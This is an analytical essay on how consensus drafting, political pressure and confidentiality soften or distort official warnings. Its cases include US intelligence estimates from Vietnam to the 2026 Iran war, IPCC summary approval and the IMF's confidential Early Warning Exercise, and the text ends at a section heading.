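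Kent thought that writers like vague phrases partly because they sound definite while letting the writer escape responsibility. But a correct word can also mislead. A 30% chance is very high for a war or an epidemic. He noted that "unlikely" correctly describes a 30% chance but leaves readers much less worried than the writer intends.

### How intelligence agencies record dissent

A US intelligence estimate does not need full consensus, because an agency that loses an argument can put its dissent in the text. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007), the agencies' representatives go through the draft line by line, then state how confident they are in each main judgement, and the clandestine service checks for discredited sources. The heads of the agencies, meeting as the National Intelligence Board, then approve the text.

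The meetings can be heated. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, describes an agency representative who turned on an editor and demanded to know whom he represented. The editor replied, "I represent the English language."

The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme let readers see who disagreed, about what, and in which direction. The agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. They added in brackets that the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme. They also judged that Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015, and noted that the State Department's intelligence bureau thought this unlikely before 2013.

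Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the estimate, wrote in The American Interest that public versions must now reflect such dissents. The agencies adopted this rule after leaving dissents out of the 2002 public paper on Iraq's weapons. Fingar also had draft assessments circulated among the agencies before policymakers saw them, because a mistaken judgement is hard to correct once an official has acted on it.

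### The opening sentence of the Iran estimate

These precautions did not stop readers from misunderstanding the estimate. The agencies' June 2007 draft had largely repeated their 2005 view that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. They then received new intelligence, spent months checking it, partly in case Iran had planted it, and concluded that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003. When the National Intelligence Board met on 27 November, its members thought this change so important that they put it in the estimate's first sentence. The agencies' new standards also required them to draw attention to changed judgements.

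In the second half of that sentence, they warned that Iran was at least keeping open the option of developing nuclear weapons. In a footnote, they defined "nuclear weapons program" as designing a weapon and enriching uranium in secret. This excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian, which was the target of UN sanctions. That enrichment mattered more to the timetable, because getting the material for a bomb was harder than designing the weapon. Treverton points out that the agencies never said this plainly in their summary.

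They had expected the summary to stay secret and to reach only senior officials who knew the subject, although Congress had asked for an unclassified summary, as the Carnegie Endowment (2007) noted. President George W. Bush released the agencies' key judgements on 3 December to inform allies of the change and because he expected a leak. Public attention went almost entirely to the opening clause. Iran's president called the estimate a "great victory", and Bush later wrote that momentum for new sanctions had faded. A month after the release, *Policy Disruption by NIE* (2008), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, was still drawing attention to the "bombshell" in the footnote.

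The agencies could have first reported that Iran was still enriching uranium and would probably be able to make enough for a bomb between 2010 and 2015, and then that it had stopped designing a weapon. The same facts in that order would have read as a warning.

Consensus made the mistake hard to correct. Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, thought the agencies would have written a public document very differently. But they had already approved the text, and Congress had the classified version, so any rewriting would have looked like manipulation. In the 1990s, the council's vice chairman and a few analysts had written the summaries themselves, outside the usual negotiation. That made it easier to write for the reader but gave a few people more power over the message.

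Bush wondered whether the agencies had understated the threat to avoid repeating their error over Iraq. The sequence of drafts suggests that they revised their judgement honestly, because they changed it after the evidence changed. Intelligence chiefs were still repeating the main findings in 2012.

### Governments and climate summaries

Governments have more control over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Scientists write a long report and a short summary for policymakers. Governments approve the report's outline and comment on drafts, then approve the summary sentence by sentence at a meeting that usually lasts a week.

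De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes how these meetings work. Any delegation can object to a sentence, and the scientists defend it or suggest new wording. If a few countries are still unhappy, they join the scientists in a "huddle". If many are, they form a contact group chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The chair treats silence as consent. If governments can't agree, they can record their differences in a footnote or in the minutes, or they can agree to delete the sentence.

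The summary must be consistent with the full report, and changing a sentence without the scientists' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Governments can therefore remove a true statement more easily than insert a false one. The scientists also have some power. When delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, the scientists threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

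*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts of eight summaries with the final versions. Every summary grew, by 17% to 53%. But the 2014 summary on cutting emissions lost three figures that grouped countries by region or income because governments objected, and its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. These cuts had more to do with who was responsible and who should act than with how dangerous climate change would be.

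The evidence on how consensus drafting affects statements about danger is mixed. A box on the UN climate treaty's aim of preventing dangerous climate change disappeared from one summary, while a similar box in another grew by a third. Findings on global economic damage more than doubled in length. *Changing climate change* reports that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a finding that warming depends on the total carbon dioxide emitted over time, but the finding's authors had prepared for resistance, and the passage nearly doubled in length.

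A longer summary is not necessarily a stronger warning, since the extra words could be caveats. For one summary, Mach and colleagues traced every change and found that the scientists had made 598 of the 886 before the meeting began, mainly for clarity, rigour and explanation. Some of these could still have been concessions to governments' written comments. One of the researchers, Chris Field, had also co-chaired the group that produced this summary. He called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*

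Scientists may also soften their own text. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on a lead author's experience, suggests that authors may avoid clear statements because of critical comments. De Pryck notes that authors look out for governments' "red lines" in advance, which can lead to self-censorship.

Consensus also tends to protect wording that governments have already accepted. At a 2023 meeting, Saudi Arabia wanted to delete "adverse" from a reference to the effects of climate change. Denmark and Chile replied that governments had already approved the word, and it stayed, according to Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting*. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Finland tried to add that fossil fuels were the root cause of climate change, but failed after Saudi Arabia objected.

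Governments can also use the consensus rule to cause delay. While planning the IPCC's current round of reports, they failed to settle the timetable and put off a decision on an expert meeting about tipping points, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*.

### Are climate scientists too cautious?

Scientists may soften their warnings before governments see a draft. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They thought scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones because their profession values restraint, and that this tendency is stronger in groups.

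Their best evidence concerns sea level and ice. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than models had predicted. Ice sheets were changing faster than the models allowed, but in its 2007 report the IPCC assumed that the flow of ice would stay roughly constant. It projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, with a caveat. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres.

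Several of the authors said this was the best judgement they could make at the time. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, offers another explanation for such cases, that scientists prefer what they can calculate to what they can only describe. One could test the two explanations by checking whether scientists also left out reassuring possibilities that they could not calculate. If they did, they were avoiding guesswork rather than drama.

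Some of the scientists Brysse and colleagues interviewed did describe softening. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that climate scientists' own best guesses were often more pessimistic than the published ones. Scientists had reason to be careful. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. A mild end to the winter prevented it. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would wait for "a complete story" before issuing another press release.

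Temperature predictions give the theory less support. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted more warming than occurred, and its next three were roughly right. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the Harvard researcher Alexis Berg argues that projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a small share of climate predictions. Their case is plausible for ice sheets and sea level but weak for climate science in general.

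### The case for consensus

Scientists can exaggerate too. In its 2007 report, the IPCC wrongly predicted that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within a few decades. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* lists this error among the events that led the IPCC to change its procedures. The claim appeared in a chapter, not in the summary that governments had approved line by line. Delegates might have missed it too, but a text that many people must accept gives them more chances to find mistakes.

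A veto can also limit the damage from one bad source. Suppose the most alarmed of the three intelligence agencies puts the chance of invasion at 99% because it trusts a lying informant. Multiplying all three agencies' odds now gives 99.7%, but the other two agencies' evidence alone supports 78%. The average of the three estimates, 76%, is very close to that, and the veto's 60% is slightly closer than 99.7%.

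Consensus can also make a warning harder to dismiss. In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chairman, reminded world leaders that their own governments had approved its latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". De Pryck writes that governments' approval is one of the main reasons policymakers regard the IPCC as legitimate.

But approving a text does not oblige a government to act on it, or even to defend it. In 2018 the United States approved a summary on 1.5°C of warming, then stated for the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At that year's UN climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a statement that would have "welcomed" the report. A government's approval also does not mean that its politicians have absorbed the message. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* found that British parliamentarians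 underestimated how soon global emissions needed to peak. Campaigners have made more use of governments' approval, citing the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits.

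## Intelligence warnings and the wishes of political leaders

Intelligence agencies write many of their warnings for the leaders who appoint their chiefs. Politicization means changing an analytic judgement, or its presentation, to suit those leaders. The historian Michael Warner (2019), in *Politicization and Advantage*, found that the phrase "politicization of intelligence" first appeared in books in the 1970s. In 1992 Congress required US intelligence to be "independent of political considerations".

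Leaders may still decide which questions they need answered. The American political scientist Richard Betts, whom Warner quotes, also sees nothing wrong with analysts presenting their findings in ways that engage leaders' concerns. He objects only when leaders' preferences determine the judgement itself.

### How leaders influence analysts

A leader can order analysts to reach a particular conclusion. The political scientist Joshua Rovner, in an essay for FPRI, calls this direct politicization. He calls it indirect when leaders only signal which answer they want and how they will treat people who don't supply it. Orders are the easiest form of influence to prove, because somebody has to receive them.

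Repeated questions can be one such signal. Suppose a minister wants evidence that a hostile government supports a terrorist group, and each search of the files has a 10% chance of turning up a false link. If the minister asks for another search after every negative answer, the chance of finding at least one false link within ten searches is 65%, even though nobody has lied or given an order.

The minister may then hear only about the search that found a link. Suppose a search finds a link 80% of the time when one exists and 10% of the time when none does. If the minister initially thought a link was as likely as not, one positive result would raise the probability to 89%. But if nine earlier searches had found nothing, the ten results together would be overwhelming evidence against a link, provided the searches were independent. Analysts can therefore mislead a minister with a true report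 if they leave out the searches that found nothing.

Leaders can also punish officials for unwelcome findings. When a leader dismisses an official after an unwelcome report, the remaining officials see only the report and the dismissal, even if the leader had another reason. Cautious officials then privately require stronger evidence before they issue the next unwelcome warning.

Finally, analysts may anticipate what a leader wants and supply it unasked, by exaggerating a danger as well as by self-censorship.

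Analysts have political preferences too. From 1965 to 1970, CIA economists insisted that North Vietnam was not moving arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville, despite growing evidence that it was. They conceded only when Cambodian officers produced proof. A CIA historian later interviewed people involved and found that some had been determined not to give the US military an excuse to expand the war into Cambodia. President Richard Nixon, who wanted to hear about such shipments, had suspected this.

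### Surprise despite warning

Betts doubts that franker analysts would prevent many surprises. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that intelligence failures are inevitable and that the worst ones are more often the fault of the leaders who receive warnings than of the analysts who write them. In *Surprise Attack* (1982), he examined sudden attacks since the Second World War began and found that the victims usually had some warning.

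Signs of a coming attack nearly always have an innocent explanation, such as a military exercise or a bluff, and the attacker will encourage people to believe it. The attacker can also postpone the attack, which makes a sound warning look like a false alarm. Mobilizing an army is expensive and could itself provoke a war. Leaders therefore have good reasons to wait for better evidence, which may not come before the attack. They also tend to interpret new reports in light of what they already believe about the enemy.

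Betts thought reforms could help only a little, because each has a drawback. Analysts who warn more readily will raise more false alarms, and leaders will come to discount their warnings.

If he is right, softening matters less than it might seem, because a blunter warning would have reached the same sceptical reader. The 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia supports him, since it was blunt and had no apparent effect. But a leader's known disbelief can also cause analysts to soften their warnings. In 1940 Stalin removed his military intelligence chief, whose successor, Filipp Golikov, was less outspoken. Golikov classed many reports that Germany would invade in 1941 as doubtful, which helped Stalin dismiss them.

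### When leaders have reason to press

In his 2011 book *Fixing the Facts*, Rovner argues that leaders usually don't try to change unwelcome intelligence, because they can ignore it. They press analysts when they have publicly committed themselves to a controversial policy and face serious opposition at home. They then want the support of agencies that appear independent, and a leaked dissent could hurt them.

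Rovner compares two episodes under President Lyndon Johnson. In June 1964, the CIA's estimators rejected the "domino theory" that the loss of South Vietnam would quickly bring communism to the rest of South-East Asia. Johnson had not yet taken the country into a large war, and his officials ignored the estimators' paper and left them alone. By the autumn of 1967, nearly half a million American troops were in Vietnam, opposition was growing, and the administration wanted the intelligence agencies to support its campaign to persuade the public that it was winning the war.

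On this account, political pressure can lead warnings to understate a threat or to overstate it. Leaders defending a war want to hear that the enemy is weakening, and those trying to start one want to hear that the enemy is dangerous.

### Vietnam, 1967

In 1966 the US military command in Saigon put the enemy's strength at about 280,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, then read captured documents in which the communists counted about 50,000 guerrillas and militia in Binh Dinh province. The military's figure for the province was about 4,500. Adams made the same comparison in other places and concluded that the national total was closer to 600,000.

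Some military intelligence officers were also raising their figures. General Joseph McChristian, the command's intelligence chief, later testified that in May 1967 he had drafted a cable reporting higher numbers. By his account, General William Westmoreland, the commander, said it would be a political bombshell and did not send it on.

That summer the agencies began negotiating a National Intelligence Estimate. On 20 August, Westmoreland's deputy, Creighton Abrams, cabled Washington that counting part-time militia would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000. The command had been telling the press the total was about 299,000 and "projecting an image of success". Abrams expected reporters to draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from the higher number and wanted the militia left out.

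The CIA sent George Carver, its senior official on Vietnam, to Saigon to settle the dispute. On 10 September he reported that Westmoreland seemed to have given an "instruction tantamount to direct order" to keep the total below 300,000. Within days Carver accepted a compromise on the military's terms, and the agencies issued the estimate in November.

| Group | Military's count in 1966 | Estimate of November 1967 |
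|---|---|---|
| Regular combat troops | About 110,000 | 118,000 |
| Supply and support troops | About 19,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | About 113,000, including militia | 70,000–90,000 |
| Part-time militia | Included with guerrillas | No figure |
| Political organizers | About 39,000 | 75,000–85,000, listed separately |
| Total | About 280,000 | 223,000–248,000 |

The agencies had raised their figures for regular troops, support troops and political organizers. The total fell anyway because it no longer included the organizers or the militia. That month the military told reporters that enemy strength had dropped from 285,000 to 242,000 in a year.

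Westmoreland had a reasonable argument for leaving out the militia, since many were poorly armed villagers, including old people and teenagers, who stayed near home. Adams replied that they laid many of the mines and booby traps that killed American soldiers. Honest analysts could have disagreed about whether to count the militia, but the military had counted them for years and proposed to stop when the number became embarrassing. The cables show both the evidence for a higher number and the motive for leaving it out, which makes this one of the best-documented cases of softening.

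At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive. The CIA then reopened the dispute over enemy numbers and argued for a much higher total. An honest count in 1967 might have made the public less confident, but it would not have revealed when or where the enemy would strike.

Adams accused the military of a cover-up in *Harper's* magazine in 1975, and the television network CBS broadcast a similar charge in 1982. Westmoreland sued CBS for $120 million. McChristian testified for the network, as did Colonel Gains Hawkins, who had run the count. Westmoreland dropped the case in February 1985, shortly before it was due to go to the jury, and CBS said it had never meant to call him disloyal. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, testified that the president had known about the dispute. His testimony is good evidence against the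 charge that Westmoreland deceived the president, but it doesn't explain why the public heard only the lower figure.

### Israel, 1973

In 1973 Israel relied on its military intelligence branch to judge whether its neighbours would attack. The branch's chief, Eli Zeira, and his senior analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the conception". Good sources had told the analysts that Egypt's leaders thought this way, but President Anwar Sadat decided in late 1972 to fight a limited war without waiting for the weapons.

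The analysts had grown more confident that spring, when Israel's army prepared for war and they correctly said it was unlikely. When Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal in the autumn, they took this for an exercise. On 5 October they described the build-up in detail and admitted that it looked offensive, but still rated the probability of an attack as low. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon, starting a war in which more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died.

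Zeira's analysts were probably sincere. They set out the contrary evidence in the same paper as their conclusion, which people hiding a danger would have had little reason to do. The researchers Uri Bar-Joseph and Arie Kruglanski argued in 2003 that Zeira and his chief analyst on Egypt had an unusually strong need for firm answers. Bar-Joseph has also accused Zeira of letting his superiors believe that secret listening devices in Egypt were switched on when they were not. Zeira disputed this. If the accusation is true, he deprived his superiors of evidence, but he may still have believed his own assessment.

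A junior officer did have his warning suppressed. Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov worked in the intelligence section of the army's Southern Command, which faced Egypt. He argued in papers dated 1 and 3 October that the exercise could be cover for an attack across the canal. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedaliah, did not send them to headquarters, where the settled view was that Egypt was only holding an exercise. Zeira learned of the papers months after the war. An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended removing both Zeira and Gedaliah from their intelligence posts.

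Gedaliah may have thought Siman-Tov was wrong, but he also had an obvious reason not to forward papers that contradicted his superiors. The papers might not have changed their minds, since headquarters already knew about the troop movements. But his superiors would at least have learned that an officer who studied the Egyptian army every day had drawn the opposite conclusion.

There is little sign that politicians pressed the analysts. Prime Minister Golda Meir's government faced an election at the end of October 1973 and had reason to welcome reassurance, but it already largely shared the analysts' view, so it had no need to press them. Israel later set up a unit to argue against its analysts' prevailing view, though this did not prevent the surprise attack of October 2023.

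### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on war, US intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

The nuclear judgement relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted them for enriching uranium. The State Department and the Department of Energy, which had the government's leading experts on enrichment, thought the tubes were more likely for ordinary rockets. Yet only the State Department dissented from the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. According to Patricia Wald (2006), in *Analysts and Policymakers*, Energy officials later told investigators they had gone along because their department "didn't want to come out before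 the war" and say otherwise.

The agencies also estimated that Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical weapons. No earlier estimate had gone above 100 tons, and Rovner notes that the new upper figure was based on the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War, not on new information. Analysts thought satellite pictures showed growing activity at suspected chemical sites, but part of the apparent growth probably came from the satellites photographing the sites more often.

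American intelligence agencies' main source on Iraqi biological weapons was a defector codenamed Curveball, whom American officers had not been allowed to interview. He turned out to be lying. The Air Force, which knew the most about drones, disputed the claim that Iraq was developing them mainly to spread biological agents.

The agencies dropped fifteen of the estimate's forty caveats from the public version. They also removed phrases such as "we judge" and played down the disagreements. In Britain, Prime Minister Tony Blair's staff worked on a similar public dossier. One of them, Daniel Pruce, suggested issuing it in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee to make it "more interesting to the media".

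### Did pressure change the Iraq estimate?

Two official inquiries, by the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2004 and a presidential commission in 2005, found no evidence that political pressure had made analysts change their judgements. But the commission found that analysts worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom". Wald, a former judge who served on the commission, describes analysts so sure of Saddam Hussein's intentions that they demanded proof he did not have weapons.

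Interviews with analysts can miss indirect influence, because analysts may not notice that they are anticipating a leader's wishes, or may not want to admit it. Rovner argues that analysts were candid about the gaps in their knowledge until mid-2002, when the administration began building public support for war. Officials then asked the same questions repeatedly. Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA official, said analysts start to focus on some subjects over others "because you know that's what your political masters want to hear".

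Rovner also describes how Iraq's foreign minister reported through intermediaries that the country had no mobile biological laboratories. A CIA officer who wanted a meeting at headquarters about this was refused and told, "It's about regime change."

The best evidence against Rovner's argument is that analysts resisted similar pressure on another subject. Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, reviewed the agencies' performance for the CIA. Officials repeatedly asked for links between Saddam Hussein and al-Qaeda, and analysts searched exhaustively but concluded that the two had no operational relationship. The analysts already agreed with their leaders about weapons, however. Kerr and colleagues thought pressure might have reinforced that agreement, but doubted that analysts would have changed their minds without the pressure.

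Michael Warner adds that the agencies produced a paper called *Iraq: Steadily Pursuing WMD Capabilities* in December 2000, before President George W. Bush took office. Pressure from Bush's officials therefore can't explain why analysts first suspected Iraq. It better explains their growing certainty, especially the unsupported figure of 500 tons and the Energy Department's vote. The contrast with al-Qaeda suggests that analysts are easiest to push when the evidence is thin and they already lean the way their leaders want.

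Critics of the war also had political uses for intelligence. Democratic senators were among those who had asked for the estimate, and Warner suggests that some may have hoped it would show that the president's claims went beyond the evidence. This is only a hypothesis, since senators about to vote on a war had good reason to want an up-to-date estimate anyway.

The agencies warned that Iraq might be hard to govern after an invasion. Kerr and colleagues found that the agencies had accurately forecast how Iraq's ethnic and tribal factions would react, but that these forecasts had little or no effect on policy. The administration paid little attention to this alarming and accurate warning about the occupation, although it welcomed an alarming report on weapons that was mistaken. Politics moves judgements towards what leaders want to hear, which can exaggerate warnings as well as soften them,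 so an inquiry that looks only for missing warnings will overlook the exaggerated ones.

### The dismissals of 2025

In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint estimates for the US intelligence agencies, concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. President Donald Trump's administration had claimed the opposite to justify deporting Venezuelans. CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* discusses leaked emails showing that Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, had asked for revisions to the council's work.

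The New York Times reported that Kent wanted the text rewritten so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. That is a political reason, whereas new evidence or a badly argued draft can be a good reason to request a rewrite. The final memo still contradicted the administration's claim.

About a week after the memo became public in May, Gabbard fired the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Each had more than 25 years of experience. Gabbard's office said the two opposed Trump and described their dismissals as part of an effort to end the politicization of intelligence, according to PBS News' *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief* (2025).

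In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Trump said the programme had been "completely and fully obliterated". The Durango Herald reported that a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, found that the strikes had set Iran back by only a few months. The assessment leaked, and Trump repeatedly attacked it. It may have been wrong, since the agency had low confidence in it and the director of the CIA soon said that newer intelligence showed much heavier damage.

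Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, on 22 August. Two people familiar with the decision attributed it to a "loss of confidence", according to The Daily Beast's *Hegseth Fires General Who Told Truth About Bombing Iran*, and the Pentagon declined to explain further. In *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner* (2025), Senator Mark Warner accused the administration of treating intelligence as "a loyalty test".

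The timing alone doesn't prove that either assessment caused a dismissal. Military Times (2025) reported that Hegseth fired two other senior officers the same day, one of whom ran the Navy Reserve and had no obvious connection to the Iran assessment. The stated reason for the council dismissals is more revealing, because if opposing the president is grounds for removal, an analyst whose evidence contradicts him has to worry about being seen as an opponent.

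### Before the 2026 Iran war

About a week before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the National Intelligence Council completed a classified report on what an attack might achieve. Two people familiar with the report told Price and Jalonick (2026, *U.S. intel assessment*) that the council thought neither limited strikes nor a long campaign was likely to bring a new government to power, even if Iran's leaders were killed. The council expected the establishment to preserve its rule and saw no opposition group ready to take over.

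The attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and within about a week senior clerics replaced him with his son Mojtaba. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Trump had spoken of a plan to "clean out" the country's leadership. The Times of Israel noted that the White House would not say whether Trump had received the council's report before ordering the attack.

Trump apparently heard similar warnings in person. The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report from August 2026, after Gabbard had left office. According to the Journal's sources, she told Trump in the Oval Office that killing Khamenei could bring in a harder-line government that was keener on nuclear weapons. She also warned that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route, and attack American forces. Trump preferred the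 assurances of Hegseth and General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, that they could handle any complications.

Officials have an interest in saying that they opposed a costly war, so these later accounts deserve some caution. The council's report is better evidence because it predates the war. Together, the accounts and the report suggest that the failure was closer to the one Betts describes, in which leaders hear a warning and go ahead anyway. Responsible Statecraft's *Like Iraq, key intelligence before Iran strikes was ignored* partly blames cuts to the National Security Council staff, who normally make agencies and policymakers confront such disagreements. But Trump also gave other aims for the war, such as destroying missiles, so he could have accepted the council's judgement and still attacked.

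### Gabbard's testimony

On 1 March the White House also spoke of an "imminent nuclear threat" from Iran, according to *Sen. Ossoff Presses Director of National Intelligence on Imminent Threat*, from Senator Jon Ossoff's office. Three days later Trump said Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks.

Gabbard presented the agencies' annual threat assessment to the Senate on 18 March. According to her prepared text, published in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (ODNI, 2026), the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and Iran had made no effort since to rebuild it. She did not read this passage aloud. According to the transcript in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she said instead that Iran "was trying to recover from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure".

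Hall and Schneid (2026) report in *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* that when Gabbard was asked about the omission, she said that time was running long and she had skipped some portions. Lack of time could explain why she cut the passage, but not why she added a more alarming one. Both statements can be true, since Iran might have been repairing other facilities without restarting enrichment. But senators who only listened would have come away more worried than those who read the prepared text.

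In 2025 the administration wanted to hear that Iran's programme was destroyed, so an assessment that it could recover within months was unwelcome. By March 2026 the administration was defending a new war, and the finding that Iran had not rebuilt was awkward.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Gabbard whether the intelligence agencies considered Iran an imminent nuclear threat. She replied that only the president could determine that. Intelligence agencies routinely estimate how soon a danger may arrive, as they did for Iran in 2007. A president does have to decide whether a danger justifies force, and "imminent" has a legal meaning in the rules on self-defence, but Gabbard could have estimated the timing and left the legal question to others.

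Kent, who had asked for changes to the Venezuela assessment, was by then head of the National Counterterrorism Center. He resigned the day before the hearing, saying that Iran posed no imminent threat (Kim, 2026, *Joe Kent, top counterterrorism official, says Iran posed no imminent threat*). He thought the evidence did not support the claim that Iran was an imminent threat.

The annual assessment also left out foreign threats to American elections, according to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026). Trump has long resented the agencies' finding that Russia interfered on his behalf in 2016, so the subject was unwelcome. The omission would count as softening only if the agencies still judged the threat serious, and the public document doesn't show whether they did.

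The dismissals of 2025 did not stop analysts from reaching unwelcome conclusions. The National Intelligence Council wrote its prewar report on Iran nine months after losing its two leaders. In July 2026, while American strikes continued, officials described a new assessment that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). The public learned of both assessments from anonymous officials. If other analysts toned down their drafts or avoided a subject after the dismissals, they may have left no document that could be leaked.

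## The IMF's confidential Early Warning Exercise since 2009

Since 2009 the IMF has presented some of its most worrying analysis to finance ministers and central bank governors in private. Officials soften a warning when they restrict its audience because the message is unwelcome. But they may have a better reason to keep warnings about banks and currencies private, because a public warning can start the panic it describes.

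### How a warning can start a bank run

The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained how this happens in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). A bank takes money from depositors, who can ask for it back at any time, and puts it into investments that take years to pay off. Suppose 100 people each deposit $100. The bank's investments will grow by half if it holds them to the end, but return only what it put in if it cashes them early. It promises $110 to anyone who withdraws early and divides the rest among those who wait.

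In a normal year 20 people need their money early. The bank cashes in $2,200 of its investments to pay them, and the remaining $7,800 grows to $11,700, or about $146 for each of the 80 who waited. But if all 100 ask for $110 on the same day, the bank has only $10,000 to meet claims of $11,000. It can pay 90 people in full and one in part, and the last nine get nothing. A depositor who expects at least 73 of the others to withdraw does better to join them, because anyone who waits will end up with less than $110.

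The bank's investments are equally good in both cases, but depositors expect different things of one another, and a public warning can change those expectations. A currency with a fixed exchange rate is vulnerable in a similar way if the central bank holds fewer dollars than people might demand. Diamond and Dybvig also showed that a government guarantee of deposits can remove the reason to run, so a warning is most dangerous for banks that borrow heavily from lenders who lack such a guarantee.

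Suppose IMF staff think a bank has a 10% chance of failing, and that its failure would do 100 units of harm. A public warning would have a 25% chance of starting a run that destroys the bank, and would otherwise shame its managers into fixing the problem. The expected harm is 10 units if the staff stay silent and 25 if they publish, so they should not publish. If they instead warn the bank's supervisors privately, and the supervisors fix the problem half the time, the expected harm falls to 5.

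If the bank has a 40% chance of failing, the average loss is 40 with silence and still 25 with a public warning. With a private warning, it is 20 if supervisors act on half of the warnings they receive, but 36 if they act on only one in ten. The case for secrecy therefore depends partly on whether the people who hear the warning act on it.

### A meeting without minutes

In 2008 the G20 governments asked the IMF to work on early warnings with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which represents central banks and financial supervisors. After a trial run in spring 2009, the two bodies began presenting tail risks to ministers and governors twice a year. According to the IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023), they look for weaknesses that could set off a crisis and suggest what governments could do about them, but do not try to predict crises.

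The IMF and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) present the exercise to the ministerial committee that guides the IMF, whose 24 constituencies represent all member countries. *The IMF Response to the Global Crisis* (Robinson 2014), an evaluation paper, describes the rules. Each constituency may send two people, and staff, observers and guests bring attendance to about 80. Only the designated lead speakers receive papers in advance. Nobody takes formal minutes, sums up the discussion or reports on it afterwards. The IMF's Executive Board hears an oral briefing about a week before the meeting. After the meeting, the FSB sends its presentation to its members, but the IMF keeps its presentation confidential.

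These rules are stricter than the danger of a bank run requires. Robinson found that much of the analysis was not especially confidential and that people outside the IMF were often discussing the same subjects. Depositors cannot tell which bank to leave from a general warning that interest rates might rise sharply. Robinson therefore recommended telling the public more, while accepting that some of the analysis could unsettle markets.

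Another reason for privacy was that the organizers wanted ministers to speak freely. Almost all the officials Robinson interviewed said their ministers and governors were very keen to attend, and most valued the conversation with colleagues more than the warnings. Although privacy can protect ministers from the markets and the press, they were not always comfortable discussing risks in front of one another, and some became quite defensive.

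Until 2012 the IMF and the FSB also agreed a written list of key risks and gave it to the Executive Board before the presentation. They dropped the list partly because it took a lot of work and did not always match the final presentations closely. Those are sensible reasons, but the list also recorded what both bodies believed at the time. Without it, outsiders have less evidence of whether they later softened a warning. The same difficulty arises with governments' unpublished tests of AI models.

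### Who approves the text

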